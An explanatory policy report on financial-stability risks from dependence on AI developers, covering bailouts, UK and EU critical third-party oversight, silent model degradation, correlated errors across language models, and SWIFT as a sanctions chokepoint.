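Large banks have to publish all 13 figures behind their scores, so outsiders can check the scores. AI developers publish nothing comparable about who depends on them. A council could start by requiring such figures from AI developers, before deciding whether any developer should face extra rules.

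### If an AI company runs out of money

The debate about bailouts concerns AI companies going bankrupt, which can happen even when their models work perfectly. Outages and failures to stop criminals from using a service are separate problems that can occur at companies with plenty of money.

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's finances. David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, replied that there would be no bailout, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from the idea. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from looking too big to fail even if the government never rescues it. Investors who expect a rescue will finance riskier projects, which creates moral hazard before any public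 money is spent. Politicians may also hesitate to withdraw support if they fear causing a crash.

Leicht doubts that a bailout would happen. The US government rescued carmakers in 2008–2009 partly because they employed so many voters, but OpenAI employs comparatively few people. If AI companies failed because they had not earned what they promised, it would also be harder to argue that they were essential to the country. Others could still use their data centres, and AI is unpopular with the public. But he finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without bringing down much of the industry, because so many other companies have made deals that depend on it.

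That last point weakens the White House's assurance, because a government can more easily refuse to rescue one company than a whole sector. In September 2008 the US government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt and then rescued AIG the next day. Lenders who remember this may doubt a promise of no bailout.

In 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector too big to fail. The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* puts large technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion. Much of the money is borrowed, and chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers also invest in one another. If a developer cannot pay its cloud bill, the cloud company may struggle to repay the loan that built the data centre, and the lender then loses money too.

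Supervisors could deal with some of this without designating any AI company. They could make banks hold more capital against loans to the sector, or limit how much one bank lends to a group of companies that depend on each other. These measures would not reach all the private funds that now finance data centres, but they would use powers bank supervisors already understand.

A crash could also leave AI more concentrated than before. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that after a bust like those in the railway industry, the dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A bailout is less necessary if, as Leicht observes, others could reuse a failed company's assets. But the likely buyers are the companies that still have money, which supports Wheeler's warning. A merger between firms with market shares of *a*% and *b*% adds 2*ab* points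 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the measure of market concentration introduced earlier. If a company with 34% of the market took over one with 10% and kept all its customers, the index would rise by 680 points.

Regulators could block such a purchase, but customers might then lose the failed company's service. The Swiss government faced a similar choice with Credit Suisse and preferred the merger. An AI regulator would be more likely to avoid a merger if it had already arranged for someone else to keep the service running.

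### If the service fails or does harm

Capital is much less useful against outages and harmful behaviour. If a loan goes bad, a bank can cover the loss with shareholders' money and carry on. An AI company's capital, like the compensation fund discussed earlier, could compensate people for harm but not undo it, and could not restart a model whose weights an attacker had corrupted. Werbach and Zaring accept that bank capital has no clear equivalent in technology. Their rainy-day fund could pay programmers to repair the damage, but customers would still have to wait.

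Designation could strengthen the companies it restrains. If investors took designation as a sign that the government would rescue a company, listed companies could borrow more cheaply than their competitors. Werbach and Zaring consider this unlikely for technology, since public money would not repair a technical disaster. The events of November 2025 suggest that they dismissed the possibility too quickly, because an AI company can also need a rescue for ordinary financial reasons. Werbach and Zaring add that listed companies could probably pass the cost of the rules on to their customers, but a firm can do this only if its customers have few alternatives. A technology list that required only drills and paperwork would not make further growth expensive, as the rising surcharge does in banking.

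The living will is the part of bank regulation that transfers best to AI companies. In the United States, regulators can reject a bank's living will, restrict the bank's activities if it fails to improve the plan, and eventually force it to sell parts of its business. An AI company's plan would have to specify who could run the model if the company failed, on whose machines, and for how long. A financial reserve would help, because a bankrupt developer still has to pay for computing. If serving its customers cost $500 million a month, a $3 billion reserve would give them six months to move elsewhere.

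A duty to hand over the service would go further. The developer could agree in advance that a cloud company would take over the model weights and keep answering requests. Customers would then depend less on the developer's survival, but the cloud company would need access to the weights, which would give thieves another target. It would also need staff who understood the safety filters well enough to maintain them.

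Regulators could also require a developer to keep its existing service in a separate company from its research. Training new models is expensive and risky, and a hospital that uses an existing model should not lose it because that investment failed. Werbach and Zaring raise the related question of whether a council should assess Amazon as a whole or its cloud business alone. In AI, though, separation would protect users only temporarily. Income from today's models pays for the next ones, and a service company that did no research would gradually fall behind in quality and security.

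All these measures aim to keep a service running, but the safest response to a dangerous model may be to switch it off. The more hospitals, banks and public offices rely on a company, the more harm a sudden shutdown would do, and the harder it would be for a supervisor to order one. A continuity plan should therefore cover deliberate shutdowns as well as accidents, for example by keeping an older, well-tested model ready for customers that cannot wait for a repair.

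## Suppliers to banks under direct oversight: the British and European rules

A bank can plan for the loss of a supplier without knowing how many other banks have made the same plan. Suppose ten banks run their payments on one cloud company's machines, and each plans to move to a second company if the first fails. Each plan may look sound to an inspector, but if the second company has room for only three of the banks, the other seven plans will fail, and none of the ten banks had the information to predict this. Britain and the European Union now let financial regulators directly oversee some of these suppliers, even though they are not banks.

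### Two outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software on its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already installed it crashed and could not restart, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses, including about $1.15 billion for banks.

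On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, left a widely used database service in Virginia without a working internet address. AWS restored the address within about three hours, but other services that relied on the database took more than 14 hours to recover fully. In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* says the outage showed how heavily British finance depends on a few suppliers. An early estimate by the risk-modelling company CyberCube put insured losses between $38 million and $581 million.

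Neither outage involved an attack. A bank that had chosen both suppliers carefully could still have lost service at the same time as its competitors.

### The British regime

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury has to consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them.

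Designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*. It usually begins with a recommendation from a financial regulator. The supplier then has three months to make its case, and the Treasury has up to three more to decide. The Treasury also tells the supplier which of its services are "material", because the more detailed rules apply only to those.

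Three regulators share the oversight: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets. Their rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but apply only to designated suppliers. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They cover the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide cloud services.

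On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, describes them as the second group in a rolling programme. BlackRock supplies other institutions with its Aladdin investment-management software, and Form3 supplies payment technology. Form3 is far smaller than Amazon, so the British test can cover a small supplier that a list based on size would miss. By early December 2026 the list still had nine suppliers, and it did not include CrowdStrike or any stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

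The regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess its resilience, and make and enforce rules for it. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026), suppliers' main duties are to rehearse severe scenarios, report incidents in stages to the regulators and the firms affected, and assess their own compliance. The regulators can also order a review by an outside expert. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* adds that the self-assessments are annual and that suppliers also meet the regulators each year to discuss the main risks.

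These powers cover only the systemic services that a company provides to finance, not the whole company, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Banks also remain responsible for their own suppliers. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes a Treasury letter saying that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability. A bank therefore cannot cite designation to defend a bad choice of supplier.

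Designation imposes no capital requirement, unlike the bank-style supervision that MetLife fought in court. This may help explain why all four cloud companies publicly welcomed designation.

Enforcement is harder. The Act lets regulators give a supplier binding directions, publish its failings and, as a last resort, restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but it does not let them fine the supplier. A ban is a weak threat to the largest suppliers, because banning AWS from British finance would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

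### The European version

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. The European Supervisory Authorities, three agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, used these registers to identify the most important suppliers. They published their first list on 18 November 2025, as National Law Review's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers* (2025) reports. It has 19 suppliers, and again none is a stand-alone AI developer.

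One of the three agencies acts as "lead overseer" for each supplier. It can demand documents, open investigations and inspect premises. If the supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

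The overseer cannot use those penalties to make a supplier fix problems found in an inspection. On matters such as security measures or subcontractors, it can only issue recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise a refusal. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

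British regulators can order a supplier to fix a fault, but they cannot fine it for ignoring the order. The European overseer has no power to order a fix, though it can fine a supplier for hiding a fault. Both therefore rely on the threat of taking away the supplier's customers, which is weakest when those customers have no alternative supplier.

The EU has been ahead of Britain in collecting information about suppliers. British firms will have to report more about theirs from 18 March 2027, and HSF Kramer expect the reports to help regulators identify further candidates for designation. Until then, British regulators will have less evidence of firms' dependence on the same suppliers, which the regime is supposed to reveal, especially where a bank uses an AI model inside another company's product.

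### Whether to designate AI developers

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and asked why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers.

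The Bank of England rejected the accusation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. The law therefore needs no amendment. But she reported that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, though the risk could rise quickly. The Bank lists the operational risks of relying on AI providers among its four main concerns about AI in finance. It has also set up a group of officials and firms with the FCA, which is studying dependence on a few model developers.

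After the July designations, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said "there may come a time" to consider designating specific AI firms. This is much weaker than the committee's January demand. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers of any kind.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues for treating a shared model developer as a candidate for direct oversight. Suppose one developer's model runs a bank's customer-service assistant, several of its internal tools and the software that reads documents from new customers. None of these may be critical alone, but they would all fail if the model did. If many banks buy from the same developer, only someone with a view of the whole sector can see how much depends on it. The same argument is used for overseeing cloud companies, and it applies whether the supplier sells machines or models.

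The urgency depends on what banks use the models for. Losing the only program that checks payments for fraud might threaten the financial system, but losing an assistant that drafts emails would not. Shelby cites a survey published by the Bank and the FCA in November 2024, in which about three quarters of financial firms already used AI but large general-purpose models made up only about a sixth of the uses. According to HSF Kramer, the Mills Review, an independent study for the FCA, predicts that much of finance's critical infrastructure will run on AI by 2030.

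Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models through their clouds, so the existing designations may already cover some of this dependence, but only if the Treasury counted model access among the material services. Even then, the regulators would be overseeing the company that hosts the model, and in many cases another company trains it and decides when to replace it.

Given the Bank's evidence, it was reasonable not to designate a developer in early 2026, but regulators should not wait for proof of systemic dependence before starting the process. The process alone takes six months, and banks can add a model to a product much faster. Regulators could ask the largest banks now which critical services use each developer's models, and whether anyone has tested a replacement.

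### When the model keeps answering

CrowdStrike's update was easy to notice because it crashed computers. After a bad update, an AI model might still reply as quickly as before and in the same format, but give worse answers. Shelby calls this "silent degradation".

British rules require a financial firm to identify its important services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption it could accept. A bank might decide that its payment checks must never be down for more than two hours. Suppose the model behind those checks catches 950 of every 1,000 fraudulent payments, but only 800 after its developer updates it. The number it misses rises from 50 to 200, but the bank records no breach of its tolerance because the service was never down.

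The rules do allow a better measure. As Shelby describes them, a tolerance can cover the extent of a disruption as well as its length, so the bank could treat the service as failed if the model caught fewer than 900. To check, it could run the same 500 old fraud cases through the model every morning. At the original rate the model would catch about 475. A fall to 400 would be obvious, but a fall to 470 might be chance, since these models can answer the same question differently on different days. The test also wouldn't show whether the model could catch types of fraud that were not in the old cases.

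Once the bank notices the fault, it needs a fallback. Shelby gives the example of a firm that replaces fixed rules for monitoring payments with an AI model and then scraps the rules. If nobody has maintained them, or the staff who could check payments by hand have left, the firm cannot use the fallback it planned. Shelby recommends rehearsing the fallback regularly, and says that one without staff or funding should not count as a safeguard.

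Banks can do only part of this work, because they cannot see inside a hosted model and may get no warning of a change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how each customer will use it, and that customers may not know those weaknesses. Microsoft, itself a designated supplier, helped pay for the research, but this is less of a worry here because the paper's conclusion that suppliers should share responsibility is hardly in Microsoft's interest.

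If the Treasury designated a developer, the existing British rules would cover some of the problem. They require a designated supplier to manage changes to its systemic services systematically, and a new version of a model looks like such a change. The duty to report incidents is less suitable, because it applies when an event seriously disrupts a service or seriously threatens the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of assets such as customers' data. A developer could argue that neither has happened if a model still answers every request on time but is worse at assessing payments.

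The regulators could close that gap by requiring AI suppliers to give notice before an update and to keep the old version available while banks test the new one. Developers often sell dated versions that stay fixed for a while, so the rule would mostly make an existing practice compulsory. But if criminals were already exploiting a security hole in the old version, a 30-day testing period would leave banks exposed while they tested its replacement. The rule would therefore need an exception for emergencies, and the developer would usually be the first to know of an emergency.

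## When many institutions use the same model

Suppose ten banks use the same AI model to assess loan applications. If the model goes offline, all ten will notice within minutes and can switch to a backup. If it underrates people who have recently changed jobs, all ten will refuse the same creditworthy applicants while the system appears to work normally. A second supplier protects the banks from an outage, but it helps these applicants only if its model assesses them more accurately.

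Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy an entire crop if all the plants are alike. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the term to similar systems, since different models can also make the same mistakes.

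### The arithmetic of ten lenders

Suppose each of the ten lenders wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a particular creditworthy applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they share a model, the chance is 10%, so 1,000 out of 10,000 creditworthy applicants cannot borrow from any of them. Either way, each lender makes about 1,000 wrongful refusals, so no lender could discover by checking its own accuracy that the others are refusing the same people.

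Every lender can wrongly refuse the same applicants even when their models overlap only partly. Suppose the lenders use different models, but one shared flaw causes a quarter of each lender's wrongful refusals. Every lender then refuses the same 250 of the 10,000 applicants because of that flaw, and adding ten more lenders with the same flaw would not help any of them.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components tend to fail together. They trained small sets of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether someone in US census data had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same records, while in others each model had its own records from the same source. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, although individual error rates were nearly identical in both cases. Sharing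 a base model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on the same images failed together more often than models built on a common base, perhaps because the base had learned from much broader data.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems for each task, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The third column below is the product of the three systems' error rates, which is the share of cases all three would get wrong if their errors were independent.

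| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Reading emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging the tone of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

All eleven datasets showed the same pattern. Competition also did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one system improved from one year to the next, only about 10% of its improvement came from cases where both rivals had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. Amazon's system corrected 303 errors on the review dataset between 2020 and 2021, and in each case at least one rival had already been right.

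### How often language models make the same mistake

Those commercial systems are older than today's language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one collection of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another collection, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

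Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

They also had 20 language models rate real résumés for real job descriptions, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used one model for the same job, 75% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable.

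Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the multiple-choice answers and found much less monoculture. Some questions are harder than others, which makes models fail together more often even when their errors are otherwise independent. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong. If the questions are equally hard and the errors independent, both models will be wrong on 4%. If instead both models get the easier half of the questions right and each gets 40% of the harder half wrong, both will be wrong on 8% of all questions, even with independent errors on the harder half. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

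However, they could only identify hard questions by which ones many models got wrong, so adjusting for difficulty can also hide a weakness the models share. When they compared OpenAI's models only with each other, the correlation nearly vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They concluded that the larger collection, which consists mostly of open-weight models, does have some monoculture, and that it seems to follow model families and developers.

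Someone refused by every lender is in much the same position whether the lenders share a blind spot or the case is hard for any model, but the cause affects the remedy. A different model may correct a blind spot, while a hard case may need more information or a human reviewer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to tell in advance which models will fail together. They collected answers from 38 current models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of text *x*, and *xy* is two texts joined together, the distance between them is

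$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

Two texts that compress to 100 bytes each and to 150 bytes together are 0.5 apart. Tieman and Markou removed the part of this distance that came only from how often each character appeared, then compared the rest with the models' errors on ten other tests. On a scale of shared errors where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs of models scored 0.167 and the most different 0.086. Choosing very different models therefore roughly halved the shared errors beyond chance but did not eliminate them.

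Differences in meaning between two models' answers did not predict how often they shared mistakes. Pairs whose answers were closest in meaning scored 0.141, and pairs whose answers were furthest apart scored 0.139. A bank therefore cannot tell whether a backup model will make different mistakes just by checking that its answers differ in meaning. The remaining excess of shared mistakes may partly reflect hard questions, because the baseline accounts for tempting wrong answers but uses each model's average error rate.

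Forecasting gives a simple way to express the cost of correlation. If the errors of *N* equally good forecasters have an average correlation of *ρ*, their combined forecast is worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 forecasters. Even a million would be worth less than 1.5. A simulated betting market with ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy on its own at 70.2%.

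Different companies' models may not do much better. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, the three together would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably overstates the problem, because even excellent forecasters miss the same surprises, and the models may have seen some of the answers during training. The paper suggests that the models err together because they learn from much the same internet text, have similar designs and are trained on human feedback in similar ways.

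Counting suppliers is therefore a poor way to measure diversity. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the measure of market concentration used earlier, would be 2,500 for four suppliers with equal market shares, whether their models made identical mistakes or completely different ones.

### When a more accurate model leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unusual happens. A simplified version of their hiring model shows how this works.

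Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. One outstanding candidate would be worth 10 to either firm, and the others would be worth 0. The firms choose in random order. Each can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is available to both. A recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and the algorithm does so 80% of the time; each ranks her last the rest of the time. The recruiters' errors are independent, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking.

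If both firms use recruiters, the chance that at least one spots her is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, so together they can expect 8.4, or 4.2 each. If both use the algorithm, they either both find her or both miss her, so the chance is 80% and each can expect 4.0.

| One firm's expected gain | The other uses a recruiter | The other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| It uses a recruiter | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| It uses the algorithm | 5.6 | 4.0 |

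Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and end up with 4.0 each instead of 4.2. Their combined total would be highest, at 9.2, if only one used it.

The harm occurs only if the algorithm finds the outstanding candidate between 75% and 84% of the time. Below that range, one firm would do better to keep its recruiter. Above it, two firms sharing the algorithm would do better than two with recruiters.

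Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. The firm that chooses second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate one it shares with the first firm, and it must do better when the first firm has used a less accurate ranking. These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but in other models sharing does no harm or even helps. The losses in their worked examples are small, about 4% in one with two firms and less than 1% in another with three.

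Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each firm chooses the source of advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible combination of choices would achieve. This holds for any number of firms and sources, but it assumes that a candidate is worth the same to every firm, that no candidate has negative value, and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A system biased against good candidates from one group could break the last assumption, and the guaranteed minimum would then fall or disappear. Even when all the assumptions hold, the result allows a loss of up to half the value, which would still be serious.

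### When sharing a model works better

A shared model can be the better choice if it is accurate enough. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants, while ten independent lenders each wrongly refuse 10%. Someone who applies to a single lender does better with the shared model. But someone who applies to two of the independent lenders has a 1% chance that both will refuse, compared with 2% under the shared model. Independence therefore helps most when people can easily try again. People can usually apply for another credit card, but a patient in an emergency department may get only one diagnosis.

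Kim and colleagues found another advantage of sharing when they simulated a job market in which each employer could hire one person. When all the employers used the same model, applicants who found jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times when employers ranked applicants at random. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies. The mistakes those models made were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but the models were also more accurate.

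A shared hosted model is also easier to correct, since one repair reaches all ten lenders, but someone has to find the flaw first. If one independent lender accepts a person whom the others refused and she repays the loan, her repayment is evidence that the others were wrong. If every lender refuses her, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Lenders that share a model could look for such mistakes by approving a small random sample of the people it rejects.

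### Herding in financial markets

Traders' decisions change the prices that other traders see, so a shared mistake can build on itself. If ten funds decide independently whether to buy or sell a share, with even chances of each, all ten will sell about one time in a thousand, but if they use the same model, they will all sell half the time. Speed makes this more dangerous, because computer programs can sell within seconds, before other investors can decide whether the lower price is a bargain.

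In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) try to estimate how much AI could amplify losses. They draw on research by Danielsson and colleagues into the danger of shared risk-management methods, and on studies of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which trading algorithms amplified. Their model combines correlated trading with performative prediction, in which a prediction helps bring about what it predicts. For example, if many AI systems predict that a company will struggle and sell its shares, the share price may fall, making it harder for the company to raise money.

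The strength of the feedback is

$$r=\frac{\phi\rho\beta}{\lambda'}$$

where *φ* is the share of institutions that use AI, *ρ* is how similar their signals are, *β* is how strongly prices affect the values that AI systems predict, and *λ′* is how much trading moves prices. The model multiplies extreme losses by 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.35, an initial loss of 100 leads to another 35, then about 12 more, and so on until the total reaches 154.

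Meng and Chen put *φ* at about 0.70, *ρ* at 0.60 and *β* at 0.28. They get a range of 0.15 to 0.35 for *r*, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. The range is a calibration, meaning it comes from putting estimates into a theoretical model. Nobody has observed shared AI models causing losses of this size.

The estimates come from the holdings that 10,957 institutions reported to the US securities regulator between 2013 and 2024. Meng and Chen inferred the 70% from how similar these holdings became, which is only indirect evidence of AI use. They also accept that their estimate of *β* does not establish cause. In stressed markets, returns varied 41% more than usual among institutions they class as human-driven, but only 8% more among those they class as AI-driven. This fits the theory, since AI-driven institutions that err together at all times would show a smaller change under stress.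 But the period contained few crises, and quarterly data cannot show what happens within minutes.

The treatment of *λ′* is also confusing. *λ′* falls as more institutions adopt AI, which makes *r* grow faster and faster. Meng and Chen describe this fall as a loss of market depth, but a market is normally deeper when trades move prices less. Their warning that the danger accelerates depends on this step.

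In the model, correlated trading makes prices more volatile, but it amplifies extreme losses only if prices also feed back into the values that AI systems predict. The problem might also be hard to reverse, because analysts in the model who rely on AI lose the skill to work without it. The bank discussed earlier, which could no longer check payments by hand, would have the same difficulty.

### Limiting dependence on one model

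*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) discusses AI agents, which can take actions such as moving money without a person approving each step. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve, but the paper gives only their own views. They argue that when many agents run on one model, part of the risk remains no matter how many agents there are, for much the same reason that a million copies of a model are worth less than two forecasters. They think monitoring cannot remove this risk, so they recommend "limiting shared dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur".

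The argument is theoretical, and its numbers are only illustrative. It assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action in time, which largely guarantees the conclusion that only prevention works. This assumption is more realistic for trades that agents complete within seconds than for unusually large payments, which a bank can hold for an hour while someone checks them.

A regulator could turn the recommendation into a cap, for example by allowing no developer's models to handle more than 40% of the payment checks at large banks. This would limit the damage from an outage or a bad update. A cap that counted suppliers would do less to prevent shared mistakes, because the nearly identical models from Google and Writer would count as two. A cap could also push some banks towards a less accurate model with the same blind spots.

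Supervisors could instead require banks to measure directly how much their models' errors overlap. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 old fraud cases through its main model and its backup, and each misses 50. If their errors were independent, both would miss only two or three of the same cases. If both miss the same 40, the backup catches only ten of the 50 frauds the main model misses, and the bank would be better off adding fixed rules or human checks. Kim and colleagues similarly want the organisations that publish model rankings to track shared errors, which they could do with answers they already collect.

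Caps make the most sense where many institutions act quickly and cannot easily undo their actions, as in automated trading. In lending, where there is usually time to reconsider, a right to have a person review a refusal may help more than a second model that makes the same mistakes.

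## SWIFT and sanctions: a shared payments network as an instrument of power

The regulators described so far want shared services to keep running, but governments sometimes order a service to shut someone out. The best-known example in finance is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, which carries most of the messages that banks send each other about international payments. The United States has used SWIFT's records to track terrorists' money, and Western governments have used the network to isolate Iranian and Russian banks. A Bank of England staff member has suggested restraining AI agents similarly, by withdrawing their access to payments.

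### Messages, owners and overseers

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks but holds no money. When a Brazilian company pays a Kenyan supplier in US dollars, its bank uses dollars it keeps in an account at a New York bank, called its correspondent. The Brazilian bank sends the correspondent a SWIFT message asking it to pay. The correspondent deducts the sum from the Brazilian bank's account and sends it through the American payment system to the New York bank where the Kenyan bank has an account. The Kenyan bank receives another message with the instruction to credit the supplier. A bank that loses access to SWIFT still owns its dollars in New York, but it has no quick and trusted way to tell its correspondent what to do with them.

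*Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) describes how SWIFT began. Banks previously sent payment instructions by Telex, a teleprinter network with no standard format, and one payment often took more than ten messages. In the 1970s Citibank tried to make other banks adopt its replacement for Telex. European banks feared an American monopoly over payment information, and in 1973 a group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative alternative, on which nearly all of them came to depend.

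SWIFT's users still own it. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) counts about 11,800 users in 2023, of which 2,335 were shareholders. Users sent 11.9 billion messages that year. SWIFT reallocates its shares every three years according to how much each shareholder uses the network, and a country's use also determines how many board members it can have.

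SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium, so Belgium's central bank leads its oversight, which it shares with the other central banks of the G10, a group of large economies. SWIFT's website describes the company as "governed by the world's central banks", which overstates their power. In 2024 the oversight rested on memoranda of understanding, though the overseers were preparing a Belgian law to support it. The central banks concentrate on operational risks such as security and reliability, while governments decide whom to cut off. After the press reported in 2006 that the US government was using SWIFT's data, the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) explained that the central banks' shared interest was financial stability.

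### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), explains how a network like this becomes an instrument of power. Linking each of SWIFT's 11,800 users directly to every other would take about 70 million links, whereas with a central network each user needs only one. Newcomers gain most by joining the network that everyone else already uses, so it keeps growing and rivals struggle to attract users. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to admit more institutions, which made even more of them depend on it.

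A state with authority over one of these central points, or hubs, can use it for foreign policy in two ways, though nobody built the hubs for that purpose. The state can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which a few guards can watch all the inmates. It can also stop others from using the hub, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

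A state can do this only if the hub is hard to avoid and the state has both physical or legal authority over it and the laws and agencies to use that authority. If several states have authority over a hub, they may have to act together.

### Reading the messages after 2001

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT gave in.

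Banks could hardly avoid using SWIFT, the company kept a copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia, and American law let the US Treasury demand those records. At first the Treasury received every message from a given period, though its later requests were narrower. Its access stayed secret until newspapers exposed it in 2006. The following year the EU and the United States agreed that the Treasury would use the data only for counterterrorism, keep it for no more than five years and let EU officials monitor the programme.

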